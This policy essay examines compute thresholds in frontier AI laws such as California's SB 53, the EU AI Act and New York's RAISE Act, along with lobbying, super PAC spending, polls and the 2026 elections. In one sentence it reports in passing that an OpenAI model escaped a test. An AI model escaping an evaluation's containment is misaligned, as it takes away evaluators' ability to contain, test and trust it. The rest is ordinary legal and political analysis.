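California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The July analysis explains their reasoning by quoting the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio led, on an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late to prevent the harm. Legislators can gather evidence before a disaster by making companies test their models and publish summaries. The expert group had drawn a comparison with the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

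There is a good case for leaving the technical thresholds to developers. If legislators had written a test score into SB 53 in 2025, developers might have found ways around it, or researchers might have discovered that it measured the wrong thing. Companies also know more about their own models than any committee does. Voters can still hold legislators responsible for the decision to delegate.

Limited evidence is a better reason for leaving test scores out of the law than for setting no limit at all. Better evidence can show how likely a model is to help someone kill 50 people and which safeguards reduce that likelihood, but not how much of that risk the public should tolerate. The legislature was confident enough to define the catastrophes it feared and put a number on them. Yet it decided only who must plan, test and report, so the public has still not decided how much risk is intolerable.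 The legislature could have gone further without choosing a test score, for example by forbidding a company to release a model that the company itself had judged likely to cause such a catastrophe.

The law also provides no way to settle that question once there is evidence. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations need not address the definition of catastrophic risk or whether the companies' own thresholds are good enough. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco cannot set a stricter limit for the companies based there.

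## How fast the numbers age and who can change them

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways at once. Developers train bigger models every year, so more models exceed it. They also find ways to reach the same capability with less computation, so a model as capable as the ones legislators worried about can fall below it. The first change is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it.

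### Counting the models above each threshold

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the largest training runs go from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 17 months.

Epoch AI's latest published count, which stops in mid-2025, lists 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that may be above it. Only two of the listed models have estimates above 10^26, xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Elsewhere, Epoch estimates that Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5 × 10^26. The Epoch figures that CSIS reported in May 2026 included GPT-4.5 above 10^26 but not Claude Opus 4. The public evidence therefore supports two models above the American threshold with some confidence, and perhaps four.

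Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 51 to 119 models above 10^25 by the end of 2026, and 12 to 38 above 10^26. The first forecast looks about right, since 33 to 55 models had probably passed 10^25 by mid-2025. The second looks too high so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even its conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gave about 10 by 2027.

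Part of the shortfall may not be real, because developers publish less than they used to. Epoch AI's table of model capabilities lists no training compute for three 2026 models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a developer doesn't disclose training compute, Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases. Epoch treats its "likely" estimates as accurate within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. GPT-5 has a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10^25, so its true figure could be below the European threshold or far above the American one.

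Growth in training compute may also have slowed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training runs that grew fivefold a year would use an ever larger share of that computing power.

This uncertainty is awkward for a legislature. California's Department of Technology will have to advise on the 10^26 threshold without knowing how many models it covers.

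### The same ability from less computation

Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. A capability that needed 10^26 operations would then need

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years later. A model that would once have triggered the American laws would be down at the European threshold, and within another year it would be under that too.

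The assumption of threefold improvement is reasonable but far from certain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues compared more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In the example, the requirement after two years could therefore be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25.

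Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), argued that much of this gain came from a single design change, the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. They also argued that small models have improved much more slowly than the average suggests. If they are right, legislators have less reason to worry about a dangerous model from a university laboratory than the threefold figure implies. Both studies measured how well models predict text, and nobody has a comparable estimate for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

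Recent models show the effect more directly. Epoch combines many benchmark results into one score, its Capabilities Index.

| Model | Version released | Estimated training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | November 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |
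| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 150 |

If the estimates are right, Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 with little more than 1 per cent of the compute, though the margins of error are wide enough that the true gap could be much smaller. The comparison between DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o is more reliable, because DeepSeek's model scores 20 points higher with about a quarter of the compute. Both Chinese models appear to fall below the 10^25 threshold, so the European presumption would not apply to either, but DeepSeek's is so close that its true total could easily be above the threshold.

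Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, concluded in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023, which Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the 6ND formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as many. She suggested that governments keep thresholds but adjust them as the field changes, and use an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

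Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, worry that a threshold will steer developers towards designs that need little compute, or tempt them to stop training just short of it and release a worse model. This is possible in Europe for a company near 10^25. It seems unlikely for a leading developer in California, which would give up a better product to avoid some paperwork and a maximum fine of $1 million. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, ask the EU's AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds because small specialised models and distillation are improving quickly. Their paper comes from a think tank whose project had support from Amazon and Microsoft.

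### Compute that arrives later

Hooker wrote before developers changed how they allocate their computing power. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025. Its disappointing reception fed a belief that bigger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's researchers concluded that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had focused on refining a smaller model after pre-training. They expected the next generation to be larger again. Their conclusion about GPT-5 depends on a high estimate for GPT-4.5. The older figure in Epoch's list, 6.4 × 10^25, would make the two about equal.

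The American laws count the compute used for refinement, including reinforcement learning, so they still cover this part of the shift. But no statute counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, and a reasoning model can do better on hard questions by working longer before it answers. The effect is strong enough that Epoch will not infer training compute from the scores of reasoning models. For the same reason, a legislator cannot infer a model's capability from its training compute.

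Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance is also falling, by 9- to 900-fold a year. A developer who cannot afford a training run of 10^26 operations may be able to afford a great deal of computation while a model works on its answers.

### A filter for the leaders

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods help everyone, including the developers with the most compute, who use them to build more capable models. New and dangerous abilities should therefore tend to appear first in the largest models and spread to smaller ones later. Kumar and Manning report the same defence, that a first filter has to catch the leading models even if it misses some of the models that follow them, which matters much less.

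GPT-5 offers a rough check on whether the thresholds catch the leading models. It topped Epoch's index when it came out. If Epoch's estimate of its training compute, 6.6 × 10^25 operations, is correct, the most capable model was comfortably above the European threshold and below the American one. SB 53 was not yet in force. If it had been, it would still have covered OpenAI as a company if GPT-4.5 had passed 10^26, but the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model would not have applied to GPT-5. That would be a serious failure for a threshold whose only purpose is to catch the leading model, and the uncertainty about the estimate is little reassurance.

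The European threshold does better on this test, but the delay it provides is short. Epoch's *Data Insights* also finds that openly published models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If the open models fall below the 10^25 threshold, as Kimi and DeepSeek's models seem to, an ability that required safeguards in the leading model could be available without safeguards in half a year. That delay is useful if governments and companies use it to fix vulnerable software, but the threshold imposes no safeguards on the open models below it once they catch up.

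One remedy is to define the threshold relative to the frontier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A legislature could enact such a formula once and not have to update it. But developers would need to know the size of their rivals' largest run, which is now usually secret. The law would also stop covering a model once another developer's training run was more than ten times larger, even though the model had become no safer.

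### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball propose regulating large developers instead of individual models, with a trigger such as a developer's annual spending on AI research and development. Many of the risks they have in mind depend on the company as a whole, including how it guards its research, what it does with unreleased models, and how several models work together. Bank and insurance regulators also supervise firms, without waiting for each new product to cross a threshold.

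A threshold set in dollars goes out of date more slowly than one set in compute. At 3 per cent inflation, California's $500 million threshold loses about 14 per cent of its value in five years. Over the same period, training runs that grow fivefold a year become more than 3,000 times larger. A threshold based on spending would also count what developers spend on refinement and reasoning, so no one would have to decide what counts as training.

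The weakness is that a modest company can build an influential model, as California's experts saw with DeepSeek. This trade-off has no clear answer, though a threshold of 10^26 also handles a small company with a dangerous model badly.

American legislators have combined compute thresholds with revenue or spending thresholds, which goes partway towards regulating companies rather than models. As training runs of 10^26 operations become ordinary, revenue and spending will increasingly determine who is covered, and these laws will move further towards regulating companies without anyone having voted for that change. They would still not cover a rich company whose dangerous model stayed below 10^26 operations, but Ramakrishnan and Ball's approach would.

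### How long the laws took

| Law | Agreement on the number | Enforcement | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Negotiators' deal, December 2023 | Fines possible from August 2026 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 | Final votes, September 2025 | January 2026 | 3½ |
| New York's RAISE Act | First passage, June 2025 | January 2027 | 18½ |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passage, May 2026 | January 2027, with audits a year later | 7 |
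| South Korea's decree | First draft, September 2025 | In force January 2026, routine fines from January 2027 at the earliest | 4½, or 16½ for fines |

Over the EU's 32 months, fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute used in the largest training run by about seventy. The largest known run grew only about tenfold, from Google's Gemini Ultra to Grok 4, though the growth of undisclosed runs is unknown. Over the same period, threefold annual efficiency gains would cut the compute needed for a given capability from 10^25 operations to about 5 × 10^23.

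Voting took up little of that time. The Council gave its final approval less than six months after the deal, and most of the rest was grace periods that the legislators wrote into the Act. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *AI Act* (2025), shows the last provisions taking effect in 2028, seven years after the Commission's proposal. New York's bill took six months to get the governor's signature, and its start date was nine months after the amendment. In South Korea, the executive postponed the fines. California shows that a legislature can bring a threshold into force within four months if it wants to.

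### Four ways to change a number

| Method | Speed | Who is answerable | Has it changed a compute threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute (the only route in the three American states) | About 8 months for the EU's AI omnibus, under 3 for New York's amendment | Legislators who vote on it, and a governor who can veto it | No |
| Yearly advice to the legislature (California) | Once a year, then the time a bill takes | The department for its advice, legislators for what they do with it | No, the first advice is due by 1 January 2027 |
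| Executive change subject to veto (EU) | Drafting time, then three to six months for objections | The Commission, and less directly Parliament and Council | No known case |
| Executive decree (South Korea) | About two months | The president and the science minister | No, though the ministry has amended other parts of the decree |

New York and the EU both amended their laws in 2026 but did not change their compute thresholds. The EU's omnibus also kept the rules for general-purpose models on their original schedule, according to National Law Review. Legislative amendment is in theory the slowest way to change these laws, but it is the only method that has changed their main provisions.

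Despite France's request, the Commission has not used its power to amend the threshold, although it has had this faster method all along. This suggests that procedure is not the main obstacle. The wording of Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, helps explain the Commission's hesitation. It must amend the threshold in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", which can call for opposite changes. The article gives it no way to weigh them, except that the result should "reflect the state of the art".

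The methods differ more clearly in who must justify leaving the threshold unchanged. In South Korea nobody has to give reasons, and the European Parliament has nothing to vote on. California's process is slower than either, but it gives legislators a recommendation every year. A legislator who ignores a published warning that the threshold misses dangerous models has at least made a visible choice. The value of this process depends largely on how frank the department's recommendations are and whether anyone reads them.

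The FRONTIER Act would allow the threshold to be raised, but not lowered, without new legislation. Raising it would account for growth in training runs, but Congress would have to act to lower it as training becomes more efficient, so the harder and more urgent correction would take longer.

### How much a legislature may hand over

EU law limits this kind of delegation. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a statute may let the Commission supplement or amend only its "non-essential elements", and must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves. In a 2012 case about border surveillance at sea, the EU's Court of Justice held that these include political choices that require the legislature to weigh conflicting interests.

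Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 to keep up with the best models is probably a non-essential change, since the legislature chose the purpose and the Commission would be adjusting the measure. Replacing compute with company revenue would be much harder to defend as a delegated act. So would setting the threshold so high that no models were left in the class, because the legislature decided that the class should exist. Setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe, if the EU ever does so, seems to be the kind of choice that the treaty reserves for elected institutions and governments.

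The American rule is looser. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away the legislative power that the Constitution grants it. But since 1928 the Supreme Court has required only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), it let the Environmental Protection Agency set numerical air pollution limits under an instruction to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a majority again declined to tighten the test.

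Compute thresholds that an agency set under a similar instruction would very likely survive a legal challenge. The Treasury already uses such thresholds in its rules on American investment in Chinese AI. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the rules ban certain transactions above 10^25 operations, or above 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological data, and require notice of others above 10^23.

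State constitutions have their own versions of the nondelegation doctrine. California's courts expect the legislature to settle the fundamental policy and provide safeguards. The legislature can then let an agency adjust a threshold, as SB 1047 would have done. In SB 53, legislators chose to keep control of the 10^26 threshold, though the doctrine did not require it.

South Korea's constitution allows presidential decrees on matters that a statute delegates "with the scope specifically defined". Article 32 of the AI Basic Act specifies what to measure but sets no minimum or maximum for the threshold, so one could argue that it delegates too much. No court is known to have considered this argument.

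### Collingridge's dilemma

The British philosopher David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its consequences to say which changes are right. By the time the consequences are clear, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

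If his account is right, a compute threshold chosen in 2023 would have aged badly no matter who chose it. The record mostly supports this. Officials in Washington and Seoul were free to depart from President Biden's stopgap of 10^26, but both kept it. Neither executive knew more than the legislatures did about which models would be dangerous, and the shared threshold has become a less reliable guide to capability at the same rate whether it was set by decree or by statute.

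Legislatures are still at a disadvantage when the evidence is good and time is short. If officials learned tomorrow that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations could cause a catastrophe, Korea could change its decree much faster than three American states could together amend their laws. That situation has not yet arisen for any of these thresholds, but they exist to deal with it.

Collingridge's advice was to give up on predicting correctly and instead watch for errors and favor decisions that are easy to reverse. Most of the laws are poor at detecting errors because they collect little public information about how much compute developers use. As for reversing decisions, none of the laws requires another vote on the threshold. The three-year expiry date in the June 2026 draft in Congress would have come close, but if Congress had deadlocked, the duties would have lapsed altogether, and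 an outdated threshold may be better than none. A statute could avoid this by keeping the old threshold in force and requiring each house to hold a recorded vote on the yearly recommendation, even if only to reject it.

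## The influence of companies and of voters

A recorded vote doesn't show whose wishes legislators followed. AI companies and their investors tried to influence AI laws through lobbying and election spending. Voters could express their views in polls and, in November 2026, in a national election. The evidence suggests that companies changed what the laws require much more than they changed the compute thresholds. Most voters wanted stricter rules, but that preference is compatible with almost any threshold.

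### What companies spent on lobbying

The best figures on lobbying spending are for Washington, because federal law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend to lobby Congress and the executive branch.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, whole year | $3.1 million | Nearly $3 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| April to June 2026 | Nearly $2 million | About $1.2 million |
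| July to September 2026 | $2.1 million | $1.5 million |

Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives Anthropic's share. Both companies still spend far less than Meta, which spent $7.1 million in the first quarter and, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), $5.9 million in the third.

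Lobbying totals depend on how companies count their spending. The government watchdog POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total on lobbying in the third quarter, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. But the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the definition in the lobbying law.

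The filings list subjects but not how much a company spent on each. Anthropic's list for the third quarter included children's online safety, export controls on chips, and who should pay for data centres' electricity. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $2.1 million concerned rules for frontier models, let alone a compute threshold.

Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of artificial intelligence, self-driving vehicles or data centres. In 2025, 3,570 people, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these topics, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Many of them work for several clients. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the lobbyist-client pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Andreessen Horowitz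 42.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their figures show that lobbying grew while Congress passed none, but not that one caused the other. They also count lobbyists on the basis of a single mention of AI, and most of the corporate activity came from outside the software industry, including from hospitals, banks and weapons makers. Few of these clients would ever train a model with 10^26 operations. The study is better evidence that members of Congress hear overwhelmingly from business.

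The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up entries in the EU's lobbying register and put the digital industry's annual spending on all digital policy at 113 million euros in 2023 and 151 million in 2025. Companies that lobby the state governments of California and New York must disclose which bills they worked on but not how much they spent on each. There is therefore no official total for California's SB 1047 or SB 53, and no official figure for checking the claim by sponsors of New York's RAISE Act that opponents spent millions against it.

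### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, was the first large one devoted to AI. It wants light federal rules in place of differing state laws. By the end of 2025, it and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million, including $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor.

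Public First, a rival network, supports stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger ones.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

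The table draws on NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The win rates are weaker evidence of influence than they appear, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs improving their records in the same way. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

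Anthropic gave Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the rival network, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred the use of its first gift for campaign advertising. Neither Anthropic nor the recipient had disclosed this restriction, and many news outlets had assumed that the gift would pay for such advertising. The restriction matters less than it appears to, because a gift for public education lets a group save its other money for elections.

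Public First Action does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it from Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the other network, Leading the Future, routed more than $30 million through newly formed Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this breaks federal disclosure rules.

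### The defeat of a RAISE Act sponsor

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district and put AI safety at the centre of his campaign. He lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by 39 per cent to 35. Leading the Future spent $8.3 million against him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which reproduces CNBC's figures. The group's advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company.

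Groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Besides Public First's $15 million, Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from one backed partly by AI workers. Governor Hochul, for whom Lasher had worked, and the retiring congressman both endorsed Lasher. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him, more than Leading the Future spent opposing Bores.

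Bores's defeat is therefore hard to blame on the industry. Betting markets gave him a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent the day before the vote, and the attacks brought him national attention. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies". Leading the Future probably wanted to frighten other politicians as much as to beat Bores, and a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill might still take that $8 million into account.

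The attempt also hurt the network. Brockman had already given $25 million, but he withdrew a planned gift of the same amount amid protests from OpenAI employees after the race. In November Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help. So did Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

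### What voters told pollsters

Support for SB 1047 in polls varied widely with how the question described the bill. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophes if they had not taken proper precautions. Seventy per cent supported it and 13 per cent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which was fighting the bill, told respondents in its poll that the bill would create a new state agency, could cost small start-ups tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might drive companies out of California. Twenty-eight per cent supported it and 46 per cent opposed it.

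Many respondents had presumably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the description they were given. The Chamber's description was less accurate than the institute's, since the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power. But the institute's description left out the bill's costs, so its 70 per cent probably overstates how many people would have supported the bill after hearing a real debate.

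The same caution applies to national polls. Anthropic (2026) justified its February donation by citing a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". The question did not mention any specific rule or its drawbacks. In the autumn, CNBC asked registered voters whether companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 52 per cent said yes while 32 per cent preferred to continue. Timing and sample may explain part of the difference, but people often support regulation in general more readily than a specific and drastic measure. Even so, the pause that a majority supported goes well beyond the American compute laws, which let developers train models of any size.

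### The November 2026 elections

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in the same poll, 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

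Lau and colleagues write that the results appear to be a mandate to address AI policy, but that it is unclear what form this will take. The public was uneasy about AI across party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans, too, opposed a data centre in their area, and that people who expected AI to do harm were more likely to object to one.

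But people can dislike a data centre for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo polled 1,000 American adults in August and invited them to explain their views on data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent raised environmental harm, such as the use of water. Fifteen per cent mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent mentioned higher utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry.

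Voters also had many other reasons to choose Democrats. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump, driven largely by the economy. A voter can name several issues as major, so the 56 per cent in NBC's poll who called data centres a major issue did not all choose a candidate because of them.

The results provide almost no evidence about whether a law should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. A town that keeps out a data centre does not change which models a company trains elsewhere. All three state laws had passed before the election, so it could not have shaped them, although legislators may have anticipated the public mood. The election may affect later legislation. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, predicted in a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's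 money.

### Did companies weaken the laws?

Regulatory capture means that the companies a law is supposed to control bend it to their own interests. On one account, AI companies did this by weakening the laws. Good evidence for this would be a provision that legislators removed after companies objected, with no better reason for removing it. The total amount companies spent on lobbying would not be enough evidence on its own.

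Company influence is clearest in California, where the Assembly committee attributed the loss of SB 53's outside audits and the cut in its maximum fine to opponents' concerns. Legislators had also removed the new regulator proposed in SB 1047 after Anthropic asked for this. The cause is less certain in New York, where the legislature replaced the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases after a campaign against the bill, but Governor Hochul also had to consider the threat of federal preemption. In Europe, the French and German governments argued for their own developers' interests but failed to prevent binding rules.

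The compute thresholds fit this account less well. Google opposed any compute threshold in the AI Act and lost, and in the last week of talks negotiators lowered it from 10^26 to 10^25, which covered more companies. The three American states kept 10^26 through every round of bargaining. Companies may have had little reason to fight a threshold that covered so few models, especially when they could reduce the duties attached to it. Raising the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million did more for young companies than a modest change in the compute threshold would have.

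Influence can also keep a bill from passing, which leaves no amended text to examine. Opponents of a federal law have several chances to stop it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, hinted at this after the election when he said that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Congress has enacted no rules for frontier AI, which suits Leading the Future's donors, but disagreement over state powers would explain much of the delay even without the donors' influence.

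### Did the leading developers want to burden rivals?

The other account is that leading developers wanted regulation because it would burden smaller rivals more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports this charge from critics of Anthropic quoted in the Wall Street Journal, and the company's reply that its concern about safety is genuine. David Sacks made a similar complaint about the 10^25 draft, which he attributes to Anthropic.

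Motives are hard to prove, but a company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for low thresholds, broad coverage and duties with high fixed costs. If an audit and a safety framework cost $5 million a year, for example, they would take up 1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent at one that earns $50 billion.

Anthropic's documented requests mostly conflict with this account. It wanted California to be able to raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and it said in February 2026 that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful models. The laws that passed exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from the main duties, but according to the account, these are the rivals the laws should hurt. If Sacks is right about who wrote the 10^25 draft, that draft could support the account, depending on which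 duties it gives small companies.

The evidence is better on subjects other than compute thresholds. When it announced its second gift, Anthropic (2026) also called for tighter export controls on chips and action against "distillation attacks" by foreign competitors. Both would hold back Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic. They may also be sound security policy, and serving a company's interest does not make a measure wrong. But legislators should expect a company to be most persuasive where its commercial interest and its stated principles agree.

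A third explanation is that an established company can reasonably accept a moderate law that makes compliance predictable and might prevent a stricter one. OpenAI's record fits this explanation. It opposed SB 1047, then supported Illinois's audits once two other states had most of the same rules, and asked for stronger duties in California after its own model escaped a test.

Companies were on opposite sides for much of this period. Birnbaum reports in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied hard against state safety rules while Anthropic pushed for strict ones. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The group favouring stricter rules claims to have spent more on the elections than its opponent.

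The division gave legislators arguments from both sides, and each side had an interest in exposing the other's weak points. Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political donations, counted $199 million in political contributions from 18 AI-related companies by July 2026, with 82 per cent coming from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic. The debate was still not representative, because people who thought that none of these companies should be building frontier models had no comparable sponsor.

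### Lobbying where nobody votes

Lobbyists would still have influence over compute thresholds if legislatures no longer set them. The European Commission is supposed to hear from civil society through an Advisory Forum, but seven months after applications closed in September 2025 it had not set one up. In the meantime, it discussed changes to the AI Act in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mainly from industry, according to 35 organisations and researchers. Their complaint appears in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules. California's experts worked more openly, but most of the submissions they received also came from organised interests.

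American disclosure rules cover some lobbying of the executive branch, and OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists the White House and the Commerce Department. But Tanglis and O'Grady describe how data-centre companies also try to influence the federal energy regulator through its consultations, which lobbying reports do not record. A former chairman of that regulator now runs a firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in one of these consultations. The coalition's members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

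Voluntary commitments give companies the most control, since companies can refuse to sign. On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, Meta and xAI agreed at the White House to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". OpenAI had lobbied the federal government during the same quarter on how to supervise AI safety.

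Legislatures can be just as closed. European negotiators settled on the 10^25 threshold in private, and Hochul and Bores bargained over the RAISE Act out of public view. But no legislator voted on the White House agreement, whereas Californians can compare the July and September texts of SB 53 to see what happened to the audits, read who objected, and look up how their senators voted.

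## Whether an elected legislature is the right body to set the line

Californians can look up how their senators voted on SB 53, but a recorded vote does not show that senators should set the threshold. A ministry could set it, as South Korea's did, and so could a panel of citizens chosen by lot or voters in a ballot measure. Political theorists have long argued about who should settle questions that divide the public, but they mostly had judges, nuclear weapons or European economic policy in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to compute thresholds.

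### Why settle a disagreement by vote

In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, a leading defender of elected legislatures, objects to courts striking down statutes. He imagines a citizen who has heard the reasons for a decision and still reasonably disagrees with it. She can ask why a few hundred legislators decided the matter instead of her, and why the legislators who shared her view did not count for more.

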